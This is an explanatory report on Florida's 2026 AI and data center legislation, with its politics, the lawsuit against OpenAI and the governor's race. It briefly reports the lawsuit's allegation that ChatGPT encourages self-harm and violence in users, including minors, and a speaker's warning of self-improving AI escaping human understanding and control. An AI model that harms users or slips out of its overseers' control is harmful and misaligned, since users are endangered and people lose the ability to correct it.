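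If the company did not cure the violation, it would have faced a civil penalty of up to $50,000 per violation plus the state's legal costs, and possibly punitive damages if it had a consistent pattern of such conduct. A single penalty would mean little to a large company, but if a court counted each account as a separate violation, the penalties for a thousand accounts could reach $50 million.

The girl's family could also have sued on her behalf for up to $10,000, plus court costs and attorney fees. They too would have had to show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly, and to sue within a year of when they learned, or should have learned, of the violation. The cure provision restricted only the attorney general, so the family could apparently have sued even after the company fixed the account.

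Violating the rules on bot notices and data sales carried the same maximum penalty of $50,000, even if the violation was not knowing or reckless, but only the attorney general could enforce these rules. The attorney general's office asked for $987,062 to hire four lawyers and two investigators to enforce them.

Much of this scheme matches HB 3, Florida's social media law for minors, including both dollar limits and the 90-day dispute period. The October 2026 ruling that HB 3 is probably constitutional would therefore help Florida defend a revived SB 482. Courts would also have to consider how far the First Amendment protects what a chatbot produces.

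### How SB 484 keeps data center costs off household bills

SB 484 passed more easily. The Senate first approved it unanimously in February, according to The Capitolist's *Data center regulation bill clears Florida Senate* (2026). FSU College of Law's *Florida's New Data Center Framework* records that the House amended the bill and passed it 92 to 16, and that the Senate accepted the changes 31 to 6. DeSantis signed it on 7 May 2026, and most of it took effect on 1 July.

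The final text, the Florida Legislature's *An act relating to data centers* (2026), applies its electricity rules to any "large load customer", meaning one that expects to draw at least 50 megawatts at a single site in its busiest 15 minutes of the month. A site drawing that much constantly would use about as much electricity as 30,000 Florida homes. This includes factories as well as data centers. Companies sharing a building count together, and a customer can't split one site into several connections to stay under the limit. But a company with two separate 40-megawatt sites would not qualify.

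The law works through tariffs, the documents in which a utility sets its prices and terms. The Florida Public Service Commission must approve them. Utilities normally recover the cost of new equipment from their customers over many years. The example below uses invented numbers to show why that matters.

A data center needs a new $100 million substation. The utility builds it and recovers $10 million a year for 20 years, including the cost of borrowing. Its million household customers together pay half of its general costs. If the utility adds the substation to those costs, households pay $5 million a year, or $5 each. A $2 billion power plant on the same terms would add $100 a year to each household's bills.

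Charging the data center the full $10 million a year solves the problem only while it stays open. If it closes after five years, the utility still has $150 million to recover. Households would pay half of that, or $75 each over the next 15 years, for a substation that may go unused.

SB 484 addresses both problems. Tariffs must "reasonably ensure" that a large load customer pays its full cost of service, including new power lines and generation, and may not shift the risk of nonpayment to other customers. In the example, the utility could demand the $100 million before building. For a power plant, it could require a long contract with a minimum monthly payment, a financial guarantee and a fee for leaving early.

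The law lets the commission approve such tools but does not require them. The Florida Senate's *House Message Summary* (2026) shows that the House made them optional and removed a requirement that the commission write statewide rules on minimum tariff requirements. The House also strengthened one protection by replacing a duty to minimize the risk of nonpayment "to the maximum extent practicable" with the flat ban on passing that risk to other customers. It gave utilities until 1 October 2026 to file compliant tariffs.

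Utilities must also be able to cut power to large load customers in an emergency, to protect the grid or prevent wider outages.

### Water, zoning and secrecy

A data center of 50 megawatts or more can't get a water permit if its use would harm local water resources or if local zoning rules prohibit it. But the state must grant the permit if the use is reasonable, doesn't interfere with existing legal users and is consistent with the public interest. Florida already applied those three tests to other large water users. The law mainly adds a mandatory hearing on every application and a requirement to use reclaimed water where a suitable supply reaches the property and using it is feasible. Applicants seeking at least 100,000 gallons a day must also submit a conservation plan that includes recycling their cooling water.

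DeSantis wanted local governments to be able to prohibit data centers. Under SB 484, they "shall maintain the authority" they already have over planning and land use, and developers cannot treat a data center as an electric substation, a category that gets favorable treatment under state zoning law. A county can therefore refuse a project under its ordinary planning rules, but the law gives it no new power to ban data centers outright.

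The Senate's bill would have voided any agreement in which a government agency promised a developer not to disclose a potential data center, with fines of up to $1,000, according to the Florida Association of Counties' *Data Center Transparency and Utility Cost Protections* (2026). The House deleted this. Developers can still ask economic development agencies to keep their plans confidential for 12 months, but data centers can no longer get the 12-month extension available to other businesses.

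### Where the law fell short

DeSantis's proposal covered electric, gas and water utilities, while SB 484's rule on costs covers only electric ones. The rule also leaves out city-owned utilities and rural cooperatives, which Florida law does not count as public utilities, so it does not protect customers of JEA, Jacksonville's city-owned utility.

He also promised "no taxpayer subsidies for Big Tech", but SB 484 does not change Florida's sales tax exemption for data center equipment. Florida Politics reported in *As state lawmakers look to court data centers* that the state's 2025 budget had extended that exemption by ten years, months before his announcement. A company can pay its full electricity costs under SB 484 and still get a tax break from the state.

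The legislature also left out his proposed ban on building data centers on farmland, along with the required setbacks, plant buffers and noise reviews. Instead, it ordered an independent study of data centers' effects, with recommendations on where to put them, due by July 2027, six months after DeSantis leaves office. It kept a narrower version of his ban on foreign-owned data centers, which bars utilities from knowingly supplying a large load customer that is based in a country such as China or controlled by its government.

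### The first tariffs

Florida Power & Light (FPL), the state's largest utility, already had a large-load rate before SB 484 passed. In *Florida planned ahead on data centers*, FPL says the law extends a principle it had already adopted to all regulated utilities. FPL's original proposal would have charged data centers over 66 percent more than other high-demand commercial customers pay, according to Florida Politics.

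Payne (2026), in *New state law to protect consumers from data center costs*, called Duke Energy Florida's tariff a "key first test" of the law. Duke filed the tariff in April 2026, before DeSantis signed the bill. *Petition for a limited proceeding to approve large load tariff* (2026), a Florida Public Service Commission staff memorandum, describes the terms. New large load customers would prepay the full estimated cost of extending service and pay a nonrefundable fee for their effect on the system. They would also accept a minimum contract length, minimum monthly bills, a security requirement and early termination terms.

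In the illustration above, the advance payment would cover the substation. The cost of the power plant would be harder to recover, because Duke would charge large load customers its existing general rates until it creates a new rate class in its next rate case. Those rates were not designed around the cost of serving a single very large customer, so they may not recover the full cost of a plant built for one.

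Florida's public counsel, Walt Trierweiler, who represents utility customers, told the commission in August that Duke's proposal "doesn't attempt to comply with the most basic provisions" of the law (DiGangi, 2026, *Duke Energy Florida asks to punt on rate for large load customers*). Duke replied that its shareholders would cover the loss if a data center failed to pay (Meszaros, 2026, *Florida regulators will decide if Duke Energy's data center tariff protects residents*). That addresses the concern about unpaid bills, but data centers' bills may still be too low.

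The commission had refused in July to dismiss Duke's petition, deciding that the dispute needed a full hearing. In October its staff recommended changes to the tariff, including changes to the security that large customers must provide. The commissioners scheduled their vote for 3 November 2026. They could approve Duke's version, reject it, or reject it and let Duke file a revised one.

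## How Republicans, industry and the legislature responded

Almost the whole Florida Senate supported the AI Bill of Rights, but it failed twice in 2026 because the Republican speaker of the House, Daniel Perez of Miami, would not bring it to a vote.

### Two refusals

Perez sent the House version, HB 1395, to four committees, which is an effective way to stall a bill. Three weeks before the end of the regular session, no House committee had heard it, according to ClickOrlando's *'Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights' frozen in Florida House* (2026). Perez said he had "massive concerns with the state's ability to deal with anything in tech", but also said he "wouldn't say it's a never".

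The Senate passed its own version, SB 482, by 35 to 2 on 4 March. *DeSantis' AI Bill of Rights clears Senate* (Caputo, 2026) names the two opponents as Erin Grall and Don Gaetz. Both are Republicans, so no Democrat voted against the governor's bill. Perez told reporters the same day that the House would not take up bills that had not already moved there, and that the House and the White House were "on the same page" about AI. SB 482 was still awaiting House action when it died on 13 March, the last day of the session (Florida Senate, 2026). DeSantis said that day he was "committed to seeing the policies ultimately prevail".

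DeSantis had already called a special session for April to redraw the state's congressional districts. In a proclamation of 15 April, the Florida Governor's Office (2026) moved the opening to 28 April and added an AI Bill of Rights and "medical freedom", meaning wider exemptions from vaccine requirements. A Florida governor can call a special session and choose its subjects, but can't make either chamber vote on them. Legislators need two-thirds support in each chamber to add other subjects.

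Perez ended the second attempt minutes after the House convened. He said House members had filed no bills on AI or vaccines, and "consequently, we will not be taking up those issues". The Senate still passed the AI bill again, 37 to 1, with Grall opposed. It died in a House subcommittee the next day. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill* that Jason Brodeur, the bill's sponsor this time, called it "probably dead" for the moment but expected the legislature to return to AI every year.

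DeSantis accused the House of "typical political shenanigans" and said that not one Republican member "could even be bothered to file a bill". He also wrote that it would be interesting to watch them "campaign as Big Tech enthusiasts", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis frustrated after state House speaker denies consideration of AI* (2026).

### Why Perez refused

The lack of a House bill does little to explain why the House did not take up the legislation in April. The House had a bill, HB 1395, during the regular session, and Perez let it sit. In April the House could have considered the Senate's bill, and members had little reason to file one that their speaker had already rejected.

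His main argument was that AI policy belongs to Washington. In remarks quoted in WGCU's *House again rejects DeSantis' artificial intelligence, vaccine measures* (2026), he said Trump's executive order showed that AI was "a national security concern" and "bigger than just one state". A week earlier he had said on television that neither the order nor the proposed federal legislation directed states to come up with "50 different proposals on artificial intelligence". That misreads the law, since states don't need federal direction to legislate. The national security argument is also much stronger for rules on how companies build advanced models than for a rule requiring parents to approve a child's chatbot account.

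Perez made a better argument in a memo to House members, warning that "short-term legislative choices can have serious long-term consequences", as with social media. Florida's years in court over its social media laws support that warning. He also expected Congress to act "soon", but it had not by December. He did not dismiss DeSantis's concern for children: "He is not wrong for wanting that."

DeSantis and Perez had also feuded since Perez became speaker. WLRN's *Florida Speaker kills DeSantis' AI regulation, vaccine repeal bills* (2026) reported that the House gave DeSantis nearly everything he asked for during most of the six years before Perez's speakership. Perez promised the House would no longer be a "rubber stamp". Axios' *Florida House snubs DeSantis again, punting AI and vaccine bills* traced the governor's weakness to his 2024 defeat by Trump, which let Florida Republicans defy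 him without seeming disloyal to Trump.

But the House also passed the data center law, SB 484, by 92 to 16, and it took up DeSantis's congressional map in the same session that it refused his AI bill. DeSantis and Trump held similar positions on both issues. Trump supported the map and was pressing technology companies to supply their own electricity for data centers. On the AI Bill of Rights, Perez had to choose between the two men. So the disagreement over who should regulate AI probably decided the outcome, though Perez's feud with DeSantis made it easier to refuse the bill. A speaker on good terms with the governor might at least have negotiated a narrower one.

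### White House pressure on Republican states

The Daily Signal (2026) reported on 23 February, citing unnamed sources, that the White House had contacted Perez and his staff about opposing the bill. One source close to the House leadership said that Perez had opposed it before he heard from the White House.

The evidence from Utah is firmer because the White House put its opposition in a letter. The bill, by Republican Doug Fiefia, would have required safety plans and protected employees who reported safety concerns. Axios reported that White House officials urged Fiefia for two weeks to drop it and offered no changes that would make it acceptable. The bill was dead by early March. In Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, blamed the "mid-session attack memo from the White House."

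More than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states protested to Trump in a letter on 3 March. Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) reports that they pointed to the exemptions in his own executive order. The White House did not directly answer questions about the letter, Axios reported. Washington Examiner's *Trump and DeSantis lock horns in GOP split over AI* quotes a separate statement in which an official said that the White House "has never told a State that it cannot enact child safety protections". That may be literally true, since the White House can't forbid a state to legislate and was instead urging legislators not to.

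Events in Tennessee and Nebraska give the assurance some support. Republicans there had introduced bills modeled on the California and New York rules for developers of advanced AI. Axios reported that legislators narrowed both bills to chatbots after White House officials intervened. The Tennessee sponsor, Ken Yager, amended his bill at the White House's suggestion and then told a committee, "It is not a broad AI regulation bill." The administration seems to object most to rules for the companies that build the leading models, and to accept some rules on how chatbots interact with children.

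By that standard, the White House should have tolerated much of SB 482, which did not regulate how companies develop or test models. It might have objected to the bill's broad limits on selling user data, but it didn't say so publicly. It denied opposing protections for minors, and an official called any report to the contrary "fatally flawed". If The Daily Signal's sources are right, the White House privately worked against a bill whose central provisions were about child safety.

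### The split among Republicans

Republicans who defend state AI laws have different reasons. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, campaigned against preemption, arguing that it would benefit tech billionaires at the expense of Trump's working-class voters. The Institute for Family Studies is concerned about children. Michael Toscano, who runs its technology program, called the White House's campaign against state bills "a culture war against Trump's own base".

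Two other Republican governors, Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and Spencer Cox of Utah, joined DeSantis in resisting federal efforts to block state regulation, according to Bloomberg Government. Thad Claggett, an Ohio legislator who wants to bar AI from any form of legal personhood, signed the March letter. He said Congress finds it "incredibly difficult" to deal with new technology. Carson Good, whom DeSantis appointed to the board that oversees Florida's public universities, was puzzled that so many Florida Republicans trusted Washington over their own state to protect children.

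Trump and his adviser David Sacks disagree with DeSantis and want one national standard. Ted Cruz and Steve Scalise led the push for preemption in Congress. Vice President JD Vance sides with them, arguing that AI will make workers more productive instead of replacing them and that China's investment makes AI a matter of national security, according to the Washington Examiner. Perez based his case more on deference to Trump than on enthusiasm for AI.

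Republicans split mostly by the office they hold. State officials would lose power under preemption, and they hear from constituents about chatbots and electricity bills, while Trump's allies in Washington would write the national rules. Josh Hawley in the Senate and Perez in Tallahassee are exceptions. Samuels, in *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns*, describes bills stalling in Republican states even though many legislators still saw an urgent need to act.

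### Objections to the Florida plan

Three months before DeSantis announced his plan, Max Gulker, Adrian Moore and Marc Scribner of the libertarian Reason Foundation made the free-market case against him in Your Observer's *Ron DeSantis is dead wrong about AI* (2025). They argue that existing laws, such as those on discrimination and child safety, already cover AI, and that new AI laws address "guesses of future problems". In their view, a law based on a bad guess does more harm than an ordinary outdated rule, because it changes how the technology develops and nobody learns what benefits were lost. They want Florida to enforce the laws it has, though they accept that comprehensive AI legislation may prove desirable later.

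This argument applies to DeSantis's warnings about mass unemployment, which are forecasts, but less well to his chatbot rules, which responded to the death of Sewell Setzer. Existing law let Setzer's mother sue the company, as the analysts would expect. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and SB 482 was meant to alert parents while they could still step in.

Industry groups focused on the bill's text. Tom Mann of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, one of the two groups that sued over Florida's social media laws, said the bill risked "significant compliance burdens while raising concerns for privacy and free expression". The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Profile in Courage* (2026), a tribute to Perez, said the bill's definition of AI was broad enough to cover weather apps. It also predicted that the parental consent rule would lead companies to demand government identification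 or biometric data from users, and that startups without "armies of lawyers" would struggle.

The weather app is a poor example for the chatbot rules, which covered only bots and companion chatbot platforms, but a fair one for the data rule, which applied to any business that used AI. The bill did not require companies to check ages, but a cautious company might have checked everyone's. The October ruling on HB 3, the social media law for minors, weakens the free speech objection. The critics are probably right about cost. An hourly notice is cheap, but giving parents access to every conversation takes substantial engineering work, which OpenAI can afford more easily than a startup can.

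Grall thought the bill was too weak, saying it "weakens protections for parents" and lulled them into believing the state was protecting their children. WLRN reported that she objected to its opt-out provision and lack of a private right to sue. The second complaint is only partly fair, since families could have sued over a child's companion chatbot account. She also called it "despicable" that an advertisement DeSantis had shared portrayed the bill's opponents as sympathizers of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

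Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told Bloomberg Government in March that DeSantis wanted to make it "nearly impossible to build a data center in Florida". The law DeSantis signed in May is much milder than that.

Some Democrats supported the bill. Anna Eskamani, a Democratic state representative from Orlando, backed rules to protect consumers and doubted that Washington would provide them, because of the influence of "these tech companies and the White House". Keith Flaugh's Florida Citizens Alliance lobbied for the bill as a way to protect children. Flaugh feared that unregulated AI would give every child a "personal, godlike authority figure" and destroy the family.

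### Is he running for president?

Some Republicans think DeSantis took up AI to prepare for another presidential campaign. "It's 2028," an unnamed party operative told the Washington Examiner, adding that DeSantis was doing this for "one reason alone". DeSantis's allies dispute that. Joshua Gellers, a political scientist at the University of North Florida, told Bloomberg Government that DeSantis might want some "daylight" between himself and Trump, but he also said that data centers matter to voters who are worried about the cost of living.

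Ambition may have played a part, since DeSantis has run for president once and is about to leave office. But he doesn't seem to have wanted a general break with Trump. He helped Trump on immigration and redistricting, and the two were still golfing together in February 2026. He also had a long record of fighting technology companies before AI became a popular target. The evidence doesn't show whether he acted from conviction or political calculation, and knowing his motive would not show whether his bill was good.

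### The attorney general's case against OpenAI

While SB 482 was stalled, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under existing laws. His office called the suit, filed on 1 June 2026, the first of its kind by a state. Uthmeier is DeSantis's former chief of staff, and DeSantis appointed him attorney general in 2025.

In the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, Uthmeier accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. He also alleges that ChatGPT encourages self-harm and violence, causes addiction and collects minors' data without meaningful parental oversight. The state is suing under its law on unfair and deceptive trade for damages and an end to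 these practices. State prosecutors had separately opened a criminal investigation after reading ChatGPT's conversations with Phoenix Ikner, whom the office identifies as the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025.

On 8 September Uthmeier proposed criminal penalties for technology companies whose AI products people use to commit crimes, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* (2026). A law that applied only to companies that knowingly helped criminals would resemble existing rules on accomplices. Without that limit, a developer could be convicted because a customer lied to it.

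Three weeks later, the attorney general asked the court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing new models until it had additional safety measures in place (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). SB 482 contained nothing so drastic. Such an order would affect OpenAI's customers everywhere, which is what supporters of preemption fear from state regulation. Yet the failed ten-year moratorium might not have prevented the lawsuit, because it exempted general laws such as Florida's deceptive trade law. The lawsuit gives some support to the Reason analysts' claim that existing law applies to AI companies, though they presumably did not expect it to be used to seek a halt to research.

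### Donalds and the new House speaker

Byron Donalds, the Republican congressman whom Trump backed to succeed DeSantis, began 2026 as an ally of the AI industry. *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'* (Caputo, 2026) reports that in March he received $5 million from one of the country's leading pro-AI super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums. The industry also courted Perez. Leading the Future, a super PAC that Mitchell links to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, endorsed him a week before his second refusal. He had already blocked the bill once, so the endorsement looks more like a reward for his opposition than a cause of it.

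Donalds changed his position, or at least his emphasis, on the day Uthmeier sued OpenAI. He said "I think that the states do need to lead" in regulating AI, according to Latin Times' *Trump's Pick for Florida Governor Byron Donalds Breaks With Him on AI* (2026). He called this a "slight disagreement" with Trump and said it was hard to get good policy through Congress, as DeSantis had been saying for months. The $5 million evidently did not stop him from rejecting preemption in public. But his view that states should lead doesn't commit him to any particular rule, and he could still sign a law the industry likes.

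Data centers became an issue in the general election. Saunders (2026) reported in *David Jolly, Byron Donalds turn AI data centers into Florida campaign battleground* that the Democratic candidate, David Jolly, a former Republican congressman, promised to pause new ones. He wanted a year to study their effects on energy and the environment, which went further than anything in DeSantis's plan. Donalds supported more construction if local people agreed and developers covered the utility costs, roughly the approach of SB 484.

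Donalds won on 3 November. He led by 50.1 to 48.7 percent when the Associated Press called the race (Cameron and Commander, 2026, *Byron Donalds beats David Jolly, becoming Florida's first Black governor*). Trump had carried Florida by 13 points two years earlier. Home insurance, taxes and Trump were also issues, so the narrow result is weak evidence of how voters see AI.

Sam Garrison of Fleming Island, Perez's successor as speaker, changed his position more sharply. In January he predicted that AI would probably be the biggest source of tension in the legislature after property taxes (Jacksonville Today, *Rep. Garrison predicts AI debate as legislative session begins*, 2026). In April he stood with Perez and said that "our hope and expectation" was for the federal government to take the lead. On 17 November, in his first speech as speaker, he urged the House to treat AI as urgent, after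 what *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term* (Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan, 2026) describes as two years of deferring to Washington.

Garrison warned of AI systems that improve themselves so quickly that people can no longer understand or control them. He said many in the technology industry expect this within a year or two. "This is not science fiction," he told members, according to The Miami Focal's *Florida Legislature Opens New Term With Affordability and AI Warnings* (2026). He created an Advanced Technology & Digital Security Committee to examine AI and oversee the state's own technology services. DeSantis, by contrast, has campaigned on children, jobs and electricity bills and said little about losing control of AI. SB 482 did not address Garrison's concern, because it had no safety requirements for the companies building the most advanced models.
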